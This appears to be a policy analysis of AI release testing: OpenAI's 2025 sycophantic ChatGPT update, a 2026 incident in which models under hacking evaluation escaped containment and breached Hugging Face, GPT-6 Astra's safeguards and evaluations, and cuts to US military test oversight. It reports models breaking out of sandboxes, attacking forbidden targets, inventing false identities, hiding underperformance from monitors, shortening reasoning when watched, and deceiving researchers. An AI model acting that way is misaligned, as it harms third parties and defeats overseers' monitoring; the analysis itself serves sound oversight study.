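OpenAI says it released the update because user signals were favourable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure, partly through the efforts of Nick Turley, who ran the product. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI shortened its testing to keep up with rivals. None of this proves that anyone released the update to make money while believing it was harmful.

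OpenAI may have had an innocent reason for releasing the update. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks whether people return because it "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". A manager who sincerely believed this would have made the same decision as one who cared only about growth, so we can't infer the motive from the decision. The motive hardly matters for the safety of the next update, because when a company uses the same measure for quality and commercial success, staff can follow the commercial interest without ever choosing to put it first.

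The evidence of pressure is stronger for later in the year. In October 2025 Turley told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the newer, safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. More documents may emerge, because in June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

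### New rules and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let users opt in to early trials and give direct feedback, and promised to publish the known limitations of even small updates.

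The rule about testers' judgement would have changed the April decision if OpenAI had followed it. But OpenAI still decides how serious a doubt must be for the rule to apply, and its commitment to such a rule is tested only when following it means giving something up, as when it shelved a model in 2026.

Later measurements suggest that ChatGPT became less sycophantic. In OpenAI's targeted tests, 14.5% of GPT-4o's answers were sycophantic, compared with under 6% for GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that early measurements of real use showed sycophancy falling by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These percentage falls do not show how common sycophancy still is in ordinary use, and OpenAI chose both the definition of sycophancy and the test questions.

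An average can also hide the conversations where flattery does the most harm. Anthropic found that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people asked it for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, according to results quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

Long conversations are another weak point. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford University and the advocacy group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI says it has made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations, but a test of single questions could not show whether that is true.

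## OpenAI in 2026: an incident during testing and a shelved release

The flattering ChatGPT update caused harm after its release, but fifteen months later, in July 2026, OpenAI caused harm during internal testing. Several of its models were being tested for hacking ability when they left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI never meant to sell did most of the damage.

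OpenAI runs such tests to learn what its models can do and which safeguards they need. It relied on the isolation to hold, and its assessment did not account for a test harming another company.

### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first steps against Hugging Face to 10 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its investigators linked the alarm to the breach the next day, and the company admitted its part on 21 July.

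In late May, about six weeks before the intrusion, an internal team saw a model using the internet without permission. Neither this nor an alert in June stopped the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 5 July the security team opened an investigation, fixed the faults it knew about and let testing resume. The people leading that response did not know what the earlier observations meant. The crew at Three Mile Island had been in a similar position after the near miss in Ohio.

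The tests were also more dangerous than the finished product would have been. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. It also had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. A test without safeguards needs stronger containment than a product does, and this one had weaker monitoring. (The Chernobyl accident also began during a safety test.)

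The choice of tasks made things worse. The evaluation included 198 problems, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the problems the models discussed with one another during the incident. A model that has learned to keep trying and gets no credit for stopping will look for another way to succeed.

An assessment tied to a release date would have missed all of this. The Next Web notes that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not apply to a model that stays inside the company.

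### The Critical threshold

In August OpenAI had a second reason to worry. Astra, a model it was preparing for release, had played no part in the July incident but was unusually good at hacking. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

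- it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems without human help;
- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level.

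Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark of known software flaws, but some of them were probably in its training data, which made the score weaker evidence of its ability. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new benchmark from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

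OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system in a laboratory, without giving it any hints. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, though that version turned out to lack some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version, and less than 12 to break into the operating system.

Two targets are hardly "many", and Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company that wanted to rate Astra lower could have cited these facts, so OpenAI deserves credit for choosing the stricter rating.

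### What the pause cost

After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

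OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use to produce their output. If that output costs $50 million, monitoring it costs about $10 million more. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The safeguards also sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including the work of people who defend computer systems.

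These costs are a better sign of commitment than a written promise, but they don't show how much risk the safeguards removed.

### The case for releasing GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. Its framework allows such a release if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders made the decision to release the model.

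OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and to stay within its assigned task. Filters and account checks are meant to stop criminals, and only vetted users get the more advanced hacking help. A monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a conversation. In one test, Astra without the other layers refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

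The monitoring layer had become weaker. It depends partly on the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, and Astra writes less of this text and controls it better. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed.

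Astra did this when instructed to, and OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break rules. But the result weakens every capability evaluation that ends in a low score, because a low score is reassuring only if the model tried to do well. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit," which it doesn't specify, unless it finds new ways to show that a model is aligned.

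### A simulation built from real work

OpenAI tried to predict how Astra would behave in use by replaying tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding tool. For each task, it removed the last reply from the conversation and had Astra write a new one, including any commands to run. Another AI system simulated the computer and returned realistic results. A monitor graded Astra's behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means an action that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking, and grade 4 means an action that was part of a broader harmful plan.

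| Result in 54,218 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grade 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Reasoning mentions a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

This is clearly better than a list of invented test questions. The tasks are real, both models get the same ones, and nobody gets hurt. The difference between 73 and 34 is much too large to be due to chance.

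The rates are low but not negligible. If staff gave Astra 100,000 such tasks a day, it would do something seriously objectionable in about 60 of them. There were no grade 4 results, but by the rule of three, their true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000 tasks, or five or six a day at that volume.

The comparison has a weakness, because the number of flags depends on how well the monitor works as well as on how the model behaves. OpenAI judged misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If, to use invented percentages, the monitor detected 90% of Sol's serious failures but only 50% of Astra's, the true totals would be 81 and 68, and most of the improvement would vanish. Many serious failures, such as deleted files, are also visible in a model's actions, which should limit the problem.

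The simulation also replays only one task at a time. The July incident developed over weeks among many models that shared what they had found, so replaying separate coding tasks would not have revealed it. OpenAI warns that its employees' work differs from what customers do.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, rejects any general claim about alignment based on the number of flags in mundane tasks. The objection is right about rare catastrophes but too strong for everyday overreach, such as using a password without permission, which is a real harm that the simulation measures directly.

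### Models that suspect a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner when their software detected an emissions test. An AI model might similarly behave better when it detects a test, even if no one programmed it to, so OpenAI looked for signs of this in several ways.

OpenAI first checked how realistic the simulation was. An AI judge saw a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. OpenAI also searched the models' reasoning for remarks about being tested. These appeared in 9.6% of Astra's simulated tasks but only 0.76% of the original records, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had made such a remark, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

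That rules out the simplest explanation for Astra's better results, which is that it behaved well only when it said it was in a test. The model may still have suspected it was being tested without saying so.

In another experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy and, in some runs, told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. In those runs, Astra wrote much less reasoning, although nobody had asked it to hide anything, and the monitor missed some of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught all of them. The practical lesson is to monitor a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

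Apollo Research found that in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, and 51% at the highest, Astra's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested. In one of Apollo's scenarios, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Apollo nevertheless said that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, given how often these suspicions appeared and how little time Apollo had. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, raised the same concern that Astra might be behaving well in order to pass.

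### What the UK AI Security Institute found

After the July incident, OpenAI built a test around the hardest hacking problems, with an easier target nearby that the model was not supposed to touch. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar test and got a different result. It gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, so no real system was at risk. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. It sometimes invented false identities to win the trust of software developers. When the instructions more clearly ruled out internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 attempts.

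One clearer instruction thus made the behaviour about 30 times rarer, which is useful to know because such an instruction is easy to add. But at the remaining rate of 2 in 500, a laboratory that ran 10,000 such attempts would still expect about 40 failures. More importantly, OpenAI's perfect result held for one version of the test but not for a very similar one.

AISI does not know how much Astra's behaviour depended on its suspicion that the exercise was simulated. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly worked out that the exercise wasn't real, the result is weaker evidence of danger. Suspecting a test can therefore make a model seem more dangerous than it is, as well as less. AISI was running further experiments on this. In separate tests, it found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted.

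### Shelving GPT-6.1 and releasing GPT-6.2

In the week of 21 September, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. On 28 September it announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, the Associated Press reported (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

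OpenAI had expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as a big improvement in working without human help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

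Persistence made the model both valuable and risky. An agent that keeps going when a task gets hard is worth more to a customer, but persistence on impossible tasks was a large part of the problem in July. A test that scored only task completion would have favoured GPT-6.1, much as thumbs-up clicks had favoured flattery in 2025.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). OpenAI wrote that month in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The release of GPT-6.2 implies that OpenAI judged it to have met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. But Jain's statement included no figure for that standard, so outsiders can't tell from it how far GPT-6.1 fell short or how much GPT-6.2 had to improve.

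### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

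The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The dispute is about what the researchers told METR and what OpenAI had authorised them to share, and the public statements don't settle either question. A company can have good reasons to restrict such information, since details of an unreleased model could help a rival or an attacker. But evaluators often learn what to look for by talking to the people who built the system.

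The dismissals could harm future assessments even if OpenAI was right about its rules. Employees who are unsure what they may say will keep vague doubts to themselves, like those testers had about the ChatGPT update. Companies and evaluators would protect both secrets and candour better if they agreed in writing what staff may say before the work starts, rather than deciding afterwards.

### How much outsiders could examine

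OpenAI let more outsiders examine its work in 2026 than the short testing times of earlier models would suggest, but it kept control of the terms:

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research | The models' behaviour in the July incident | OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July |
| UK AI Security Institute | Astra's alignment, and how easily monitors could follow it | Too little time to test monitoring during long tasks |
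| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage by Astra | Three days, two of them with fast access to a version whose reasoning was visible |
| Irregular | Astra's hacking ability | Isolated tests without public internet access |

METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the incident, compared with 37 in OpenAI's own technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The week they examined included the breach but not the missed warnings of May and June, which are the most important part for judging whether OpenAI's process works.

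Apollo had three days, far fewer than the EU Code's 20 business days. More time would have helped, because Apollo and AISI both named questions they could not answer. For example, AISI measured abilities that could help Astra evade a monitor but did not test whether it evaded one.

Outside testing also carries a new risk, because a model that can escape from OpenAI's laboratory might escape from a small non-profit's. OpenAI said in August that it would recommend security controls to its testing partners. This is sensible, but the controls make independent testing more expensive and could leave only a few organisations able to do it. One answer is for evaluators to work inside the developer's secure systems, with a guaranteed right to publish.

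### Should the company decide alone?

People who think the system worked have a good case. OpenAI treated a threshold as crossed on doubtful evidence, stopped valuable training runs and gave up a release planned for the following month. It also acted on its test results, whereas in 2025 it had overridden its testers.

But OpenAI also set the threshold, chose most of the tests, judged the results and made the decision. Its leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and under the framework only a committee of the company's own board oversees them. Hugging Face had no say in whether testing should resume in early July, though it suffered the consequences.

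OpenAI also shelved the release under unusual scrutiny, two months after the incident and a day before AI executives were due at the White House. Shelving a model would be harder with less scrutiny, if a rival were ahead and nobody outside the company knew the model existed. OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument. In its policy proposals, it has called for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop".

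A regulator with a veto could make worse decisions than OpenAI did in September. If it had too few experts, it would either approve whatever the company sent or delay harmless models for months. But it would not need to run every test itself. Its main advantage would be that it loses nothing when a release is late, and to use that advantage it would need access to the evidence and the power to block a release.

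### A fixed wait before internal use

A fixed waiting period is one way to limit a company's discretion without a large regulator. For example, a developer might have to keep each new frontier model away from its ordinary staff for 30 days while its own testers and outsiders examined it. Such a rule is easy to check, and a manager in a hurry can't shorten it. It would also give a group like Apollo several weeks to test the model instead of three days.

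It would not have prevented the July incident. The model was still under evaluation when it reached Hugging Face, so the clock would either have been running or not yet have started. OpenAI had about six weeks to act between the first sighting of the problem and the intrusion, but it had no rule that made somebody stop the tests.

A fixed period is also the same for every model, though 30 days may be too long for a minor revision and too short for a model that can hack a browser unaided. The starting point is also hard to define, because developers test many intermediate versions while training continues. A company could start the 30 days with an early version and then give its staff a much-changed model when they end.

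OpenAI now uses conditions instead. An Astra model must pass alignment tests before staff can use it, then go through a period of restricted use before most employees get it as a coding agent. This fits the risk better than a fixed date, but OpenAI's description of the restricted period gives no minimum length, so the company could cut it to a day under pressure. A short minimum that nobody can waive, followed by conditions that can only lengthen the period, would be stronger. Controls on what a model can reach would have to begin even earlier, before the first test in which it can run code.

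## The US military: fast fielding and independent testing

OpenAI built its models, ran most of the tests and decided what to release. The US military has kept those jobs partly separate since 1983, when Congress created an independent office to oversee how the armed forces test their weapons. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut most of that office's civilian posts, and in January 2026 it said it wanted new AI models in service within a month of their public release.

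### How the military tests a weapon

Suppose the Army is buying a small drone that uses AI to pick out enemy vehicles on video. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes three kinds of test that such a system might go through. (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.)

In developmental testing, engineers from the manufacturer and the government check the design. They might fly the drone over a field of parked trucks and count how many it finds. Live-fire testing measures how well a system survives enemy weapons and how much damage its own weapons do. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the drone in realistic conditions, perhaps against other soldiers who hide their trucks under nets, put out decoys and jam the radio link.

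Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users". Few tests of frontier models would meet that definition, because specialists run most of these tests in a laboratory.

The Army, Navy and Air Force carry out their own operational tests. The independent office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests. It approves the test plans for major programmes, can send observers and has a legal right to see all the data. The director reports to Congress every year and is independent of the officials who buy weapons. The director can't veto a purchase, but Congress and the Secretary of Defense hear about faults from someone who gains nothing when a weapon enters service.

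### Why AI is harder to test

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) examined whether the Air Force could test AI as well as it tests aircraft. The study attributes much of the Air Force's strength to 75 years of rigorous testing, with a large trained staff and steady funding. According to Federal News Network, the service could not yet test AI with nearly the same rigour. The study is old by the standards of AI, and the Pentagon has since issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but the problems the study raised remain.

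An AI system's ability depends on its data. In 2021 an Air Force general, Daniel Simpson, described an experimental AI that looked for missiles in sensor images. It did well on images like those in its training data. When the images came from a different angle, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its stated confidence was 90%. A tester who used only images like the training data would have passed it.

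Developers also retrain AI after a test, so the results may no longer apply. The same problem has occurred with older weapons. In 1964 the Army changed the gunpowder in the cartridges for its new M16 rifle, and in Vietnam the rifles jammed. A congressional inquiry blamed the powder more than anything else and found that no test data justified the change. With AI, the effect of a change can be harder to notice. Suppose the drone's software identifies 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, including 19 of the 20 that show ambulances. After retraining, it gets 960 right, but only 8 of the ambulances. The drone is now much more dangerous to medics, even though its overall score has risen from 95% to 96%.

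Adversaries cause a different problem. An enemy will study the drone to find out how to confuse it, whereas pedestrians do not study driverless cars this way. If one pattern of paint makes a tank look like a bus, every tank may soon have it. The failure rate in a test is then a poor guide to the failure rate in war, because the enemy chooses the conditions after the test.

Finally, performance depends on the operators as well as the machine. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the crew had very little time to question it. Suppose an AI misidentifies 5% of targets. A rested operator who catches four in five of these mistakes would cut the team's error rate to 1%, while a tired operator with ten screens who catches one in five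 would leave it at 4% with the same software. Testing the AI alone would not reveal this difference, which is a strong argument for operational tests with ordinary users.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff, and ended its contractor support within seven days. His order, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

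Before the order, the office had 126 civilian posts and had filled 106 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). A defence official's count at the time, in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), was only 82 civilians. Depending on which figure one uses, the order removed between 63% and 76% of the civilian staff. The number of posts later rose to 45. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit of the reorganisation, gives figures for each area:

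| Civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The office also oversees fewer programmes, with 173 on its list in 2025 compared with 265 in 2024. Some of those removed had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from 2.1 before the staff cuts to 3.8 after them. Staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They also lost access to a contractor's store of test data for about two months.

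The $300 million saving is about 0.03% of the roughly $1.07 trillion defence budget that Senate appropriators have recommended for 2027. The argument for the cuts therefore has to be mainly about speed.

### The AI strategy of January 2026

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 9 January, makes that argument openly. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, tells its staff that "speed wins". The main provisions on testing and release are:

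- Suppliers and the military must be able to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of public release. This is a main criterion for buying models in future.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where staff must eliminate "blockers".
- The leading projects must report each month on how quickly they deploy AI. Later funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how it affects their missions.
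- Staff should learn through "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from users in days.

The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law requires for major weapons programmes. But a chatbot or software agent may not be part of such a programme, in which case the board can waive most of the rules on testing it.

The projects in the strategy carry very different risks. One gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom will use them for paperwork, where a wrong answer may only waste time. Another develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it), where a wrong answer may kill the wrong people. The strategy does not set a period longer than 30 days for projects of this second kind.

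Usage is also a doubtful way to decide which systems deserve more money, because planners may like an assistant that agrees with their plans. OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT in 2025.

### What Congress, auditors and the test office have done since

GAO concluded in June 2026 that the cuts had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. It was especially concerned about the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast-track route for new weapons. The office oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on this route in February 2026, and its staff feared that the armed forces could use the route to avoid tests.

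*Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the audit found a higher risk of hidden faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, because only a year had passed and an office with fewer testers will document fewer faults whether or not the weapons are good.

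Congress has tried to restore some of the lost capacity. Its defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. Lawmakers also demanded a report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and still had not sent it by May 2026. In August members of the armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

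The House passed its version of the next defence act by 216 votes to 212 in July, but a vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor failed, according to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group (POGO, 2026). The December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is still a bill. It has sections on the office's deputy directors, the availability of the office's annual reports and a government store for test data.

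The section on annual reports follows a dispute that began on 30 July, when the Pentagon removed the links to 25 years of the reports. DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal because other countries could use AI to find weaknesses in American weapons, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays a Bloomberg story. The worry is reasonable because AI is good at piecing together scattered details. But POGO found that the files were still on the website on 17 August, so a foreign intelligence service could have downloaded them even though an ordinary reader would have thought they were gone. The law still requires the office to give Congress a version with no restrictions on sharing.

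DOT&E itself now emphasizes speed. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes combining developmental and operational testing wherever possible, using data from a weapon's whole life, and building diagnostics into software to find faults early. The office is also studying whether it has enough staff.

### The case for speed

GAO found in 2025 that 79 major US weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable version. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that military operations in 2026 exposed slowness in buying new technology and learning from modern battlefields.

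Delaying safer equipment can kill people. In 2007, roadside bombs in Iraq were killing soldiers in ordinary Humvees, and the Pentagon bought thousands of heavier, mine-resistant trucks while it was still testing them. Some models had faults, but waiting for a truck without faults would have left soldiers in vehicles known to be unsafe.

The argument is even stronger for AI because models improve so fast. Suppose the drone's current software misidentifies 5% of vehicles and a new version misidentifies 2%. If soldiers use it to check 10,000 vehicles a month, each month that testing delays the new version results in 300 extra mistakes. A better model may also replace the one being tested before a long test ends, as Anthropic found with its laboratory trial.

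Some lessons can be learned only from use, as with driverless cars. In Ukraine, both sides have repeatedly changed their drones as the enemy learned to jam them. Testers on a range could not have predicted each change, and a force that needed a year to approve an update would have lost most of its drones in the meantime.

Hegseth summarized the case for fast fielding in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that the Pentagon buys something that disappoints, and operational risk is the chance that troops fail or die because they lack what they need. The trade works if a disappointing weapon costs only money, but if nobody finds the weapon's faults before a battle, the troops bear the acquisition risk as well.

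### The case for independent testing

The Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, was supposed to protect American tanks. In 1980 prototypes shot down unmanned jets and helicopters on a test range. Some later trials went badly, but the Army expected to fix the problems and began buying the gun in 1982. In 1985 soldiers used it in mock battles under DOT&E's oversight. The office concluded that the gun did not adequately protect friendly forces and was out of order too often. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled it that August, after the Army had spent about $1.8 billion.

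The range trials had measured whether the gun could hit an aircraft, while the mock battles measured whether it could protect the forces around it, which also depended on its crew, its reliability and the tactics of enemy pilots. Supporters of the gun could still have defended it, because the office found it better than the one it was meant to replace. The case shows that a weapon can do well on a range and fail in something closer to a battle, but we can't infer from one famous success how often operational tests find a serious fault.

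Independent testing matters because the people who run a programme want it to succeed. Congress gave DOT&E responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986 after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026).

GAO also disputes the idea that testing makes programmes late. Officials often blame delays on problems found in testing, but in GAO's view those problems usually show that the original plan was too optimistic. The faults would exist without the tests, and fixing them costs more after the factory has built 500 copies.

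Field use is a poor substitute for testing when soldiers cannot see the fault. They will notice if a drone crashes, but they may never learn that a drone labelled a civilian truck as a missile launcher, because the strike destroyed the evidence.

### When is a test worth the delay?

A simple calculation makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose a new system has a serious flaw with probability *p*. Fielding it with the flaw would cause a loss of 1,000 units, which could stand for lives, money or some mixture. A test finds and fixes the flaw half the time, and the delay costs 5 units. The test pays for itself when:

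p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 5, so p > 1%

| Chance of a serious flaw | Loss that the test prevents, on average | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | −4.5 |
| 1% | 5 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | +45 |

For a familiar radio, engineers might know from hundreds of earlier models that *p* is near 0.1%, and they can skip the test. For a new AI agent, credible estimates of *p* could easily range from 0.1% to 10%. An officer who wants to field the agent now and a tester who wants another month can both calculate correctly and still reach opposite answers because they use different estimates.

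A needless test wastes 4.5 units, while skipping a necessary one loses 45, which favors testing. If the only possibilities are 0.1% and 10%, testing is the better choice as long as the higher figure has more than a 1 in 11 chance of being right. But there is no track record for estimating that chance either.

The other inputs are uncertain too. During a war, the delay might cause a loss of 50 units, and then the test is worthwhile only if *p* is above 10%. Learning from use can also raise the threshold. If the flaw becomes apparent after a loss of 100 units and engineers can repair it before it does more harm, the threshold is again 10%. If the first failure is the whole catastrophe, the threshold stays at 1%. The case for speed is therefore strong for cheap drones that fail visibly and one at a time, but weak for an AI that advises on targets across a whole army.

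Skipping the test, like releasing an AI model, implies an estimate of the risk. With these figures, skipping it makes sense only if *p* is below 1%. The January strategy makes a similar judgement when it says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It applies this to all systems without estimating either risk, though it may be true of many of them. The Barrier Removal Board could do better with little extra work. Before each waiver, it could write down how likely a serious flaw would have to be for the waiver to be a mistake, and ask someone outside the programme whether the true likelihood might be higher.

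### Making tests faster

The threshold also falls if testing causes less delay. Suppose a quick test costs 1 unit of delay instead of 5 and finds 40% of serious flaws instead of 50%:

| Chance of a serious flaw | Net gain from the full test | Net gain from the quick test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −4.5 | −0.6 |
| 1% | 0 | +3 |
| 10% | +45 | +39 |

The quick test is worth running whenever *p* is above 0.25%, and it is better than the full test when *p* is below 4%. People who disagree about *p* may therefore still agree on a quick test. They could also run the quick test first, then give the system to a few units while the full test continues.

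GAO recommends something similar for all weapons, based on how leading companies develop products. Testers join a programme at the start, test each version as it appears and regularly ask users for feedback. They also use a "digital twin", a computer model of the system that engineers can test before building or changing the real one.

For an AI model on a 30-day schedule, testers could keep a private library of battlefield scenes and run every new version through it overnight. They would score ambulances separately. The new model could then run alongside the old one for two weeks, with its advice recorded but not followed, before one unit used it for real. The old version would stay ready in case of trouble.

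This would catch many of the faults that retraining causes, but it would miss any fault not in the library, and an enemy would look for exactly those. So the testers would still need periodic mock battles with soldiers who are free to cheat.

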